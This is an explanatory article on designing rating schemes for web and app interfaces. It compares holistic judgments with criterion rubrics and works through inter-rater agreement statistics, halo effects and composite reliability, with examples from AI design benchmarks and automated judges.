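# Rating interface design: separate criteria or one overall judgment

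## What raters are asked to do, and how their agreement is measured

Interface evaluation means judging how good a web page or app screen is. The raters are end users, professional designers and, increasingly, automated judges (language or vision-language models that score a design or pick the better of two). Any rater can give one overall verdict, called a holistic judgment, or score the design on named criteria such as layout and color. Researchers disagree about which method gives better data. They dispute whether named criteria make raters agree more, and whether the total of the separate scores still reflects what designers mean by good design.

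Developers of design-generating models use these judgments as ground truth, the human labels they test a model against. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but a landing page has no single right answer. In *FigmaEval*, a benchmark for AI agents that work in the design program Figma, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave the agents identical briefs and image files and got visibly different screens back. There was no reference layout to compare the screens with, so people had to judge which were better. Developers also train reward models on human choices. A reward model scores each design, and developers then train a generator to raise that score, so the generator learns to reproduce any systematic mistake in the labels. Researchers also use human labels to test automated judges. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested such judges on 654 pairs of web pages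 for which human annotators had already recorded a preference.

### One page, four ratings

A landing page for a bicycle repair shop might have a headline, a large photograph, a price list, a booking form and an orange button that reads "Book a repair".

Some studies ask raters for a single overall score. *Grounding GUI Design in Computational Psychology* (2026) uses a typical question: "How would you rate the visual quality of the user interface?", with 1 for very poor and 10 for excellent. This is quick, and it leaves the rater to decide what counts. One rater may take off three points for a crowded price list and another for an orange button, but if both give a 7, the data don't show the difference. A validation experiment in the same work added four statements, each rated on its own ten-point scale of agreement: that everything in the layout goes together, that it is pleasantly varied,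 that the colors are attractive and that the layout looks professional. These statements move toward separate criteria, though the rater still has no description of what a 4 or an 8 looks like.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees the shop's page beside a second version, perhaps with the form above the photograph, and picks the better one. A strict rater and a lenient rater can give the same answer, since neither has to place the page on a scale. Comparing every pair takes more judgments than scoring each page. Twenty pages need twenty overall scores from each rater but form 190 pairs. Researchers therefore often collect judgments on only some of the pairs and fit a statistical model to the results. Huang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each competitor a strength *s* and gives the probability that A beats B as *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Their raters were professional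 designers who chose the better piece of work overall. The designers did not know which AI model had made each piece, and the left and right positions were in random order.

With a criterion-level rubric, the rater scores each criterion separately, following a written description of each level. The rater might give the repair shop 4 out of 5 for layout, 3 for typography, 4 for color, 2 for hierarchy, 3 for responsiveness and 5 for functionality. For hierarchy, level 2 could mean that the main button competes with several elements of equal weight. The scores add up to a composite score of 21 out of 30, and the separate scores show that hierarchy lowered it most. These scores may be less independent than they appear, because a rater's general impression can pull them toward each other (the halo effect). Rubrics vary widely in size. In *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), professional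 designers scored web pages from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, after reviewing example pages to settle how to use the scale. The FigmaEval rubric has 22 criteria worth 53 points in all, each with quality levels and a note of the evidence to look for.

A checklist is a rubric whose items the rater marks pass or fail, such as whether the booking button is visible without scrolling or whether the form rejects an empty phone number. A page that passes eight items out of ten scores 8. Li and colleagues arranged items of this kind in a tree with three main branches: the intention behind the user's request, the static quality of the page and its dynamic behavior. The items are the leaves of the tree, and their results feed into a total at the root. Pass/fail items need less interpretation than a five-point scale, but they don't record how well the page meets each one, so a button that only just fits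 on the first screen gets the same mark as one that nobody could miss.

### The six criteria and what a rater must see

The rubric in the repair-shop example uses six criteria that recur in the design literature under varying names. They differ in what the rater needs to see to apply them.

| Criterion | What the rater judges | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Alignment, spacing, proportions, use of empty space | A screenshot |
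| Typography | Choice of typefaces, sizes, weights and line lengths, and how easily the text reads | A screenshot |
| Color | Palette, contrast between text and background, consistent meaning of each color | A screenshot |
| Hierarchy | Whether the most important content and the main action stand out, and in what order the eye meets the rest | A screenshot |
| Responsiveness | Whether the page adapts to narrow and wide windows without overlaps, cut-off text or sideways scrolling | A resized window, or screenshots at several widths |
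| Functionality | Whether links, buttons and forms do what they should | A working page |

Web designers mostly use "responsiveness" as it is used here, to mean that a page adapts to the size of the screen. The word can also mean how fast a page reacts to a click.

A competent rater can judge most aspects of the four screenshot criteria from one image, but some require more. A screenshot shows the color of the repair shop's button at rest, but raters need a working page to see its color under the pointer or the red of an error message. Hierarchy can also be sound on a laptop but fail on a phone, where the photograph pushes the button off the first screen. A screenshot is nearly useless for judging functionality, because raters can see that the orange button looks pressable but not whether pressing it books a repair.

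Studies differ in what they give raters to judge. Deng and colleagues chose criteria that raters could judge reliably from a rendered page: color, typography, imagery, layout, component consistency, visual style consistency, quality of the written copy, and the fit between image and text. They left out responsiveness and functionality. Huang and colleagues had automated judges look at screenshots and at the structure of the Figma file, including whether layers have meaningful names, but the agents delivered designs, not running applications. WebDevJudge supplies the source code, a screenshot and a live page, so its raters can interact with the page.

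The same word can also mean different things in different studies. The FigmaEval rubric includes reading hierarchy under "information organization" and groups typography and color under "visual presentation". A high layout score in one study is therefore weak evidence about layout in another. A study that used only screenshots also cannot support a claim about interface quality as a whole.

### Agreement on choices

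Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same designs the same scores, or the same order, allowing for chance. The simplest measure, percent agreement, is the number of items to which two raters gave the same label, divided by the total number of items. It does not allow for chance.

The trouble with percent agreement is that raters who pay no attention still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ), a coefficient for two raters who sort items into categories, subtracts that share:

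κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates kappa's chance term by multiplying, for each category, the share of items the first rater put there by the share the second rater put there, then adding the products. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

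*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) found that two professional designers agreed, on average, on 62.4% of two-way choices. Suppose each picks the left-hand design half the time. If they chose at random, they would both pick left on 0.5 × 0.5 of the pairs of designs and both pick right on another 0.5 × 0.5, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.624 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.248, or about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

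The correction for chance is larger when one label dominates, as on checklists, where most pages pass most items. Suppose two raters each pass 90% of pages on some item and agree on 85% of pages. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. The checklist item has much higher percent agreement than the two-way choice but a lower kappa. Statisticians disagree about whether kappa corrects too heavily in such cases. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, describes Gwet's AC1 as an alternative that is more stable when the labels are lopsided.

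There is no settled view of how high kappa should be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the usual threshold for acceptable agreement at 0.6. On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, 0.248 counts as "fair". James reports an argument that fixed cut-offs like these are too rigid for subjective tasks, and design is clearly one.

### What ties do to the figures

Many pairwise studies let raters call a tie, and this choice can change percent agreement more than rater quality does. Before building their checklist tree, Li and colleagues had two expert annotators label 100 pairs of working web pages. The annotators agreed on 65.0% of pairs with ties counted and 91.3% with ties left out.

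Chance agreement explains some of that gap. The finished benchmark has 269 pairs where the first page won, 276 where the second won and 109 ties. If the two annotators used the three labels in those proportions, they would agree by chance about 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a choice between two labels. Kappa would then be about 0.44 with ties and 0.83 without, so the gap remains after correcting for chance.

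Most of the disagreement comes from the tie label. The annotators agreed on 65 pairs, including any they both called ties. If the 91.3% agreement rate covers only the pairs on which both named a winner, they disagreed about which page was better on at most 6 pairs. In at least 29 of the 35 disagreements, then, one annotator called a tie and the other named a winner.

A forced choice removes disagreement over whether two pages are tied, but it adds disagreement when raters who see no difference have to guess. Dropping ties after rating keeps only the easy pairs, where both raters had a preference. The 91.3% agreement in WebDevJudge, which excludes ties, and the 62.4% in DesignPref therefore can't be used to compare their raters, because the designers in DesignPref had no tie option and the hard pairs stayed in.

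### Agreement on scores and rankings

Kappa in its basic form treats a 4 against a 5 as a complete miss, exactly like a 1 against a 5. For rubric scores that throws away information. Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher chooses how to count a disagreement. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores, researchers usually square the difference, so a disagreement between scores of 4 and 5 counts as 1, and one between scores of 1 and 5 counts as 16. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, so it can be used when each designer has scored only part of a collection. In the two-way example, the observed disagreement is 0.376 and the chance disagreement is 0.5, so alpha is 0.248, the same as kappa.

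Kappa and alpha can differ on the same labels. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) gives an example in which two coders agree on 10 of 15 items, with a kappa of 0.39 and an alpha of 0.34. This contradicts James's claim that the two are mathematically equivalent for two raters, unordered labels and no missing data. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, whereas alpha pools all raters' labels and adjusts for small samples. The difference almost disappears when there are many items and the raters use the labels at similar rates. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.80 and accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions, so 0.248 is far too low by this standard.

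The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual coefficient for numerical scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its general form as a ratio of variances, which for design ratings reads:

ICC = variance between designs / (variance between designs + unwanted variance)

The ratio is near 1 when the designs differ a lot and the raters differ little about each one. Estimating it from *k* ratings of each design requires the mean square between designs (MSB), which reflects how far apart the designs' average scores are, and the mean square within designs (MSW), which reflects how much the ratings of the same design vary. The basic formula for a single rating is (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (*k* − 1) × MSW).

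To interpret an ICC, readers also need to know whether it describes a single rating or an average, and whether it counts a constant difference between raters as disagreement. Averaging three raters divides the unwanted variance by three, so an ICC of 0.40 for one rater becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/3) = 0.67 for the mean of three, even though the raters agree no better. A rater who always scores two points higher than the others lowers an absolute-agreement ICC but not a consistency ICC. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both and reporting both whenever they differ, because a difference means that some raters are systematically stricter.

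Kendall's tau (τ) ignores the scores and looks only at order. Take every pair of items in two rankings. The pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item first and discordant if they do not. For *n* items,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2)

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. FigmaEval ranks eleven AI models once by designers' choices and once by rubric scores. Eleven models make 55 pairs. In the published figures, 48 pairs are concordant, 6 are discordant, and one is tied because two models have the same win rate, so τ is (48 − 6)/55, or 0.764. (Huang and colleagues label this figure tau-b, but tau-b corrects for ties, and the published numbers then give 0.771.) All six discordant pairs fall among five models whose win rates are within three percentage points of each other, but tau gives a swap between near-equals the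 same weight as a swap between the best and worst models.

Tau for a ranking of models also measures agreement on averages over many designs, where errors partly cancel, rather than agreement on a single design. The rubric's ordering matched the designers' for 48 of 55 pairs of models (87%), but for only 76.58% of individual pairs of designs.

A small example shows how much these coefficients can differ. Suppose two raters score four landing pages out of ten. The first gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the second, who is more generous, gives 4, 6, 8 and 10.

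| Coefficient | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | No page gets the same score twice |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 | Chance alone would produce some matches |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.71 | A gap of two points is small beside the spread of the pages |
| ICC, absolute agreement, single rating | 0.77 | The constant two-point gap counts as unwanted variance |
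| ICC, consistency, single rating | 1.00 | The constant gap does not count |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | The order is identical |

A paper could describe these raters as agreeing perfectly or not at all, and the arithmetic would be correct either way. Which description is more useful depends on how the scores will be used. If a benchmark needs only the order of the pages, the second rater's generosity does no harm. If it has a pass mark of 7, the first rater passes one page and the second passes two. The rating format also tends to determine the coefficient, because choices and checklists produce categories, while rubrics produce scores. Comparing a kappa of 0.25 for overall choices with an ICC of 0.70 for a rubric therefore reveals very little about whether the rubric helped. A fair test would have comparable raters judge the same designs in both formats, then apply one coefficient to the same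 kind of data from each.

### Reliability and validity

A rating method must be reliable, meaning that raters agree, and valid, meaning that its scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. Suppose a rubric scores typography by counting typefaces, so that a page with one typeface gets 5, a page with two gets 4, and so on. Everybody can count typefaces, so every coefficient above will be 1. But if the whole repair-shop page is set in a single thin typeface, at a size most customers cannot read, it will score 5, while a readable page with two well-matched typefaces will score 4. The rule is perfectly reliable but not valid, because the number of typefaces is related to the quality of the typography without being a measure of it.

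James makes the general point that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may come from real ambiguity in the material rather than careless raters. Two good designers may disagree about the orange button because one wants the page to feel lively and the other wants it calm. A stricter rule about orange would make them agree without settling which of them was right, and it might discard something they both know about color.

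Rubrics are particularly at risk of raising agreement by measuring the wrong thing, because the easiest way to raise agreement on a criterion is to replace it with something countable. A study that shows only that raters agree more when they use a rubric has not ruled this out. It also has to compare the composite score with evidence from outside the rubric. Huang and colleagues compared it with the overall choices of professional designers who could not see the rubric scores. This check is sensible, but it treats holistic judgment as the standard when holistic judgment is one of the two methods being tested. A researcher could avoid this circularity by measuring whether customers manage to book a repair, but that would test usability and leave out most of what designers mean by typography and color.

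## When splitting a judgment raises agreement, in theory

Two designers can differ for several reasons when one gives the repair-shop page a 7 and the other gives it a 4. They may think equally well of the page but use the scale differently, with one reserving scores above 5 for exceptional work. They may have noticed different things, for example if only one tried to read the small print in the price list. Or they may have noticed the same things but prefer different kinds of page. Whether a rubric makes them agree depends on which reason applies.

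### What a rubric can remove

Written descriptions of each level help reduce differences in how raters read the scale, because both raters have to match the page to the same sentence. But descriptions alone may not be enough. Jönsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics, and *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) summarizes their finding that rubrics can improve reliability if they are analytic (scored criterion by criterion), specific to the topic, and accompanied by worked examples or rater training.

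Raters who share a rubric can still differ greatly in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 student essays on the five official criteria of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below. All twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so a correlation would not have revealed their differences in strictness. On a separate set of English essays, the models' averages spanned 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

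A rubric most clearly helps when raters disagree because they pay attention to different things. A rater who has to score typography will at least look at it. But a rubric doesn't help if the material lacks the necessary information, as when a rater has to score responsiveness from one screenshot.

A rubric can include an instruction for raters to set aside their own preferences, though it cannot change those preferences. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested this on hate speech, where people's standards also differ. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters.

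| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. If this carries over to interfaces, designers given a rubric with only a one-line definition of "hierarchy" will still use their own standards. The detailed guidelines did improve agreement, but Röttger and colleagues make clear that they did so by getting annotators to apply one specified belief in place of their own. That suits a company enforcing a content policy, but not a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful. A benchmark of "good design" could serve either purpose, and its developers should decide which before they write the rubric.

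Some apparent differences in taste come from a vague brief. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why annotators prefer different AI responses to the same request. It found that personal taste was one cause, but also that some requests were so underspecified that both responses were valid interpretations. For example, "Make a landing page for a bicycle repair shop" doesn't specify whether the customers are commuters or racing cyclists. Two designers who imagine different customers will score the page differently under any rubric, and a fuller brief would help them agree more than a better description of level 4 in the rubric would.

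It therefore helps to find out why raters disagree before rewriting the criteria. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers, and sorted labeling problems into five sources, each with its own remedy. Annotators who ignore the instructions need feedback or retraining. Ambiguous instructions need rewriting, and so, they suggest, do instructions that leave room for personal values. Data that lack the necessary information need reprocessing or removal. The last source is the wrong raters, such as AI systems in a task meant to collect human preferences. Managers who blame all disagreement on carelessness end up dismissing raters for faults in the task.

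Asking raters to score some designs twice, weeks apart, can help show why they disagree. If one designer gives a design a 4 both times and her colleague gives it a 7 both times, carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. If subtracting each rater's average score then removes the gap, they differed only in strictness. If a gap remains, they probably value different things. Few researchers collect such data. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported retest reliability.

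### The reliability of a composite score

Strictness, inattention and taste all affect a score in the same way, by moving it away from the average raters would give. A researcher can therefore work out what happens when adding up one rater's scores on several criteria.

Each score can be written as true quality plus a deviation. "True quality" here means only the average score that a very large pool of raters would give, which may not be a valid measure of anything. Scores on every criterion are scaled to have a variance of 1 across designs. True quality accounts for a share *r* of that variance and deviations for the other 1 − *r*, so *r* is the reliability of one rater on one criterion (the single-rating ICC).

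Two correlations determine the rest:

- *t* is the correlation between true qualities. It is high if pages with good typography also tend to have good layout.
- *e* is the correlation between one rater's deviations. It is high if a rater who scores a page's typography above the average rater's score also scores its layout above it.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus all the covariances, and *m* criteria have *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances. For true quality, each variance is *r* and each covariance is *rt*, so the total is *mr*(1 + (*m* − 1)*t*). For deviations, the total is *m*(1 − *r*)(1 + (*m* − 1)*e*). The reliability of the composite is the true part divided by the whole, and the leading *m* cancels:

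R = *r*(1 + (*m* − 1)*t*) / [*r*(1 + (*m* − 1)*t*) + (1 − *r*)(1 + (*m* − 1)*e*)]

This version assumes that the criteria have equal weight and that *r*, *t* and *e* are the same throughout. With six criteria, *r* = 0.35 and *t* = 0.7, the true part is 0.35 × 4.5 = 1.575 whatever the value of *e*. Both values are illustrative, and measured correlations come from surveys of real designs.

| *e* | Variance from deviations | Reliability of the composite |
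|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 × 4.5 = 2.925 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 × 5.5 = 3.575 | 0.31 |

If the rater's deviations are unrelated, six criteria double the reliability, because a point too many for color tends to offset a point too few for layout. At *e* = 0.7, the composite is exactly as reliable as one criterion. A composite is more reliable than a single criterion only when *t* is larger than *e*. Adding scores strengthens whatever they have in common, so if a rater's deviations have more in common than the qualities do, the composite is less reliable than a single criterion.

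Longer rubrics do not solve this problem. With *e* = 0.4, going from six criteria to 22, the number in FigmaEval, raises reliability only from 0.45 to 0.47, and adding more criteria cannot raise it above 0.49.

A high *e* is the halo effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 as ratings of separate features taking on "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole". A rater who loves the photograph on the repair-shop page may add a point each for layout, color and hierarchy, so the composite counts one reaction three times. If absolute agreement matters, general strictness has the same effect, because a harsh rater gives lower scores on all six criteria.

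The halo effect lowers reliability only when raters' impressions differ. If every rater likes the photograph equally, they all give that page higher typography scores, and the formula counts the increase as true quality. Agreement then rises even though the typography scores are less valid.

### More criteria or more raters

The other way to improve a score is to ask more people. For *n* raters judging the same thing, the true quality is identical for all of them (*t* = 1), and if they work independently, their deviations are unrelated (*e* = 0). The formula above then reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula:

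R = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.35, averaging two raters gives a reliability of 0.52, and averaging six gives 0.76. Adding more raters can bring reliability as close to 1 as desired, which adding criteria cannot do when there is a halo effect.

New raters do take more time, since each one has to study the page before scoring anything. Suppose studying the page takes two minutes and each score takes another twenty seconds. The table keeps the earlier values, with *e* = 0.4.

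| Arrangement | Rater time per page | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one criterion | 2 min 20 s | 0.35 |
| One rater, six criteria | 4 min | 0.45 |
| Two raters, the same criterion | 4 min 40 s | 0.52 |
| Three raters, six criteria each | 12 min | 0.71 |
| Six raters, a different criterion each | 14 min | 0.71 |
| Six raters, the same criterion | 14 min | 0.76 |

Without any halo, one rater with six criteria would reach a reliability of 0.71 in four minutes, so using criteria would be much faster. With a moderate halo, reaching 0.71 takes three such raters and twelve minutes. Adding a second rater on one criterion raises reliability more than having the first rater score five more criteria, though the two raters' scores give no information about the rest of the page.

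The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the raters are different people, or at least make different mistakes. Asking one automated judge the same question repeatedly doesn't meet this assumption, because averaging the answers reduces random variation but not the judge's own bias. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the twelve models gave reproducible scores (a coefficient of at least 0.80) from a single call, and the other three needed two calls. But even the best model had a larger error than a second trained human on three of the four English essay sets.

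Averaging also doesn't resolve a difference in taste. If half the designers want a calm page and half want a lively one, a large panel will give a stable score that matches neither group's opinion.

### How large the halo effect is

The best way to measure *e* is to compare raters who score every criterion with raters who score one each. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) did this with 2,000 student essays. Four groups of 40 trained raters each scored a single trait (development, organization, voice or conventions) on a four-point scale. A fifth group scored all four traits, and a sixth gave one holistic score. Correlations between traits ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 when different raters scored each trait, and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same raters scored all four. The essays were the same in both cases, so halo probably explains the increase, although the raters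 were not randomly assigned to groups.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of *t* and *e*. Each correlation used the sum of two raters' scores. In the single-trait groups, one rater's reliability averaged 0.505, or 0.67 for a pair by the Spearman–Brown formula. Dividing the average correlation between traits, 0.54, by 0.67 corrects it for unreliability and gives *t* ≈ 0.80. In the all-traits group, the pair reliability was 0.62, so true quality explains 0.62 × 0.80, or about 0.49, of the average correlation between traits, 0.67. The remainder must come from deviations, which make up 0.38 of the variance, so *e* ≈ 0.46.

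Since *e* is below *t*, one rater's four scores together have a reliability of about 0.54, against an average of 0.45 for a single trait. Four raters with one trait each would reach about 0.78. Four raters who each scored all four traits would reach about 0.82, with four times as many scores. Individual scores were also slightly less reliable when raters scored all four traits, at 0.39 to 0.49 instead of 0.47 to 0.55. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping several traits in mind.

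These estimates assume that the single-trait groups were free of halo, which may not be true. In the same study's statistical model, the single-trait scores also shared some variation that the traits did not explain. A person asked only about organization may still be reacting to the whole essay.

The 0.46 figure comes from trained scorers rating essay traits, so it shouldn't be treated as a constant for designers rating design criteria. Halo estimates also depend heavily on the method. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between a rater's scores after a statistical model accounted for essay quality, rater strictness and criterion difficulty. His estimates for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when he fitted the model to human scores alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when he also included scores from language models.

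A researcher who ignores halo will overestimate the reliability of a rubric, sometimes by a lot. Individual Psychometrics' *Composite Scores* gives the standard advice that more reliable and more correlated components make a more reliable composite. The advice about correlation holds only when the correlation is between qualities, not between deviations, and a single rater's scores mix the two. In the six-criterion example with *e* = 0.4, the correlation between one rater's scores is 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.505. R Documentation's *composite_rel_scalar* describes a function in the statistics language R that computes composite reliability from the average reliability and the average correlation. Given 0.35 and 0.505, the function returns 0.82, but the correct value is 0.45. The safe procedure is to have at least two people apply the whole rubric and then correlate their totals.

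Changing the order of work can reduce halo. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, on written applications to a university program, recommends scoring one component across all applicants before starting on the next. For web pages, this would mean judging the typography of all twenty pages, then the color of all twenty, and so on, so a judge would open every page six times. Automated judges can score criteria separately with less effort. When Sunkavalli requested each criterion in a separate call, the median halo among six inexpensive models fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

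### Separate ratings against one overall rating

The arithmetic so far compares a composite with a single criterion, not with a holistic rating. A designer who gives the repair-shop page a 7 overall has presumably already considered its layout, color and typography. If she gave them the same weights as the rubric and combined them without error, her 7 would be as reliable as the composite, and the rubric would take longer without improving reliability.

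Raters probably don't combine their views on separate criteria that neatly. *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* recorded assessors of professional competence as they thought aloud, and found no common pattern in how their views on separate areas contributed to the overall score. One assessor settled on about 83% from an "overall sense" of the performance. A composite with fixed weights removes the disagreement that comes from raters using their own weights. But a rater may be sure that a page is good and unsure whether to credit its layout or its hierarchy, and then the separate scores will be noisier than the overall one.

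The reliability of a holistic rating therefore has to be measured. In the six-criterion example, a rubric with *e* = 0.4 would be more reliable than a holistic rating with a reliability of 0.35, but less reliable than one with a reliability of 0.50. Lai and colleagues cite two studies of essay marking in which holistic scores were more reliable and one that favored analytic scores. Their own holistic raters agreed exactly on 52% of essays, compared with 54–61% for the separate traits, but this again compares an overall score with single criteria, not with their total.

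Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) compared overall and separate ratings directly in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. The US National Institutes of Health had declined to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals because nobody had tested them on scientific material. In the first study, people at scientific conventions rated presentations with either one overall score or a score on each of five criteria. Separate ratings gave higher inter-rater reliability in four of six sessions, significantly so in three, and the difference was significant across all sessions combined. In the second study, on posters, separate ratings again gave higher reliability, but the difference was not significant.

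That is decent evidence that splitting helps sometimes but not always. The paper's other result, that separate ratings had a smaller variance in 35 of 43 sessions, is weaker than it looks. An average of five imperfectly correlated scores normally varies less than one score, even if the raters agree no better about which talks were good.

In one study, 115 employees rated their own jobs on 13 scales on two occasions. *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* reports that combining their separate ratings by a fixed rule improved agreement between employees. Their overall ratings were just as stable from one occasion to the next and matched the ratings of supervisors and job analysts just as well. One would expect this if the fixed rule mainly removed differences in how much weight each employee gave each criterion.

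Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, examined how well each kind of rating reflects the rater's own views. In the first two experiments, participants rated colleges overall and on each of four characteristics, and chose between colleges in pairs. The combined separate ratings followed the four characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did, partly because each separate rating responds to only one characteristic. The pairwise choices are a better test. Separate ratings predicted them better than overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges to judge, but the second experiment found no such advantage with 60. The advantage may therefore not hold for design benchmarks, which usually have far more than ten pages.

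Participants in all three experiments preferred giving overall ratings. The third experiment, with job applicants, tested whether this was because an overall rating makes it easier to act on a criterion that appeals to the rater but has no legitimate place in the decision. Raters generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics when they gave separate ratings, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

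## Survey evidence on whether design quality has separate parts

Splitting a rating into criteria is worthwhile only if layout, color and the other criteria are partly separate qualities. If every page with good color also had good layout, separate scores for the two would measure the same thing. Psychologists have looked for separate qualities by asking people to rate websites on dozens of statements, then studying which answers rise and fall together.

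### How factor analysis finds dimensions

The usual method is factor analysis. A researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of statements, assumes that a few unobserved factors cause these correlations, and estimates how strongly each statement depends on each factor. That strength is called the statement's loading on the factor, and it normally lies between −1 and 1.

The correlation between two statements should equal the product of their loadings if they depend on the same factor, or that product multiplied by the correlation between the factors if they depend on different ones. Suppose "The colors are appealing" and "The color composition is attractive" have loadings of 0.83 and 0.91 on a color factor. Their correlation should be 0.83 × 0.91, or 0.76. Suppose also that "The layout appears well structured" has a loading of 0.85 on a simplicity factor, and that the two factors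 correlate at 0.6. The layout statement should then correlate with the first color statement at only 0.83 × 0.85 × 0.6, or 0.42. If that correlation were near 0.7 in people's answers, one factor would explain all three statements.

In exploratory factor analysis, a program searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations, and the researcher decides how many factors to keep and what to call them. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which statement belongs to which factor, then checks how well that model fits the data. Neither method can find a quality that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

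### Two questionnaires about website aesthetics

Lavie and Tractinsky (2004), in *Assessing dimensions of perceived visual aesthetics of web sites*, ran four studies and found two dimensions. Classical aesthetics means order and clarity, and it overlaps with many of the rules that usability experts recommend. Expressive aesthetics means the designer's creativity, originality and ability to break conventions. The five classical items are "aesthetic", "pleasant", "symmetric", "clear" and "clean", and the five expressive items are "creative", "fascinating", "original", "sophisticated" and "uses special effects". The repair-shop page could score well on the classical items because its price list is tidy, and badly on the expressive items because it looks like other repair shops' pages.

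In *Facets of visual aesthetics*, Moshagen and Thielsch (2010) objected that no item on this list mentions color, and that a low score for "pleasant" doesn't tell a designer what to change. They also objected that special effects and symmetry are not attractive in themselves. When 256 web users rated the importance of different aspects of a site's looks, symmetry came second from last. Because of these problems, Moshagen and Thielsch built a new questionnaire, the Visual Aesthetics of Website Inventory (VisAWI). They started with a pool of 84 statements based on a literature review, the users' ratings and interviews with ten experts.

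Moshagen and Thielsch took several attempts to settle the number of factors. In the first round, 300 people rated seven websites. One common rule gave 14 factors and a comparison with random data gave five, but the researchers chose six because that solution was easiest to interpret. In the next round, 506 people rated 20 other sites. Two pairs of factors had correlations of 0.97 and 0.88, so the researchers merged each pair. The four remaining factors correlated with each other at 0.60 to 0.74. Both rounds used Finnish websites with disabled links so that the German participants would judge the appearance and not the content.

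The final version has 18 statements, which participants rate from 1 to 7. A further 512 people used it to rate 42 German websites, and the four-factor model fit their answers acceptably. The same people rated each site's overall appeal on seven pairs of opposing adjectives and its usability on a separate scale.

| VisAWI facet | Example statement | Correlation with overall appeal | Correlation with perceived usability |
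|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | "The layout is easy to grasp" | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Diversity | "The layout is inventive" | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Colorfulness | "The colors are appealing" | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Craftsmanship | "The site is designed with care" | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| All 18 statements | | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The total accounts for 64% of the variance in overall appeal (0.80 squared), while no single facet accounts for more than about 50%. Part of this gap arises because the total averages more statements and so contains less noise. After correcting for this, the total still correlates more strongly with appeal (about 0.83) than the best facet, craftsmanship, does (about 0.77). The facets therefore seem to carry some distinct information about appeal. However, the same people rated the facets and appeal in one sitting, so a general liking for a site may have raised all these correlations.

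Simplicity correlates slightly more with perceived usability than with appeal. Although it is meant to measure beauty, people seem to rate its statements partly by how easy they think the page would be to use.

### Changing one part of a page

An experiment gives better evidence that design quality has separate parts than a correlation does. Moshagen and Thielsch had a professional designer make two color schemes of matched brightness for one website, and randomly assigned each of 78 people to one version. The better scheme raised the colorfulness score from 4.26 to 4.96, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. None of the other three facets changed by more than 0.10, so people can apparently dislike a page's colors without rating its structure lower.

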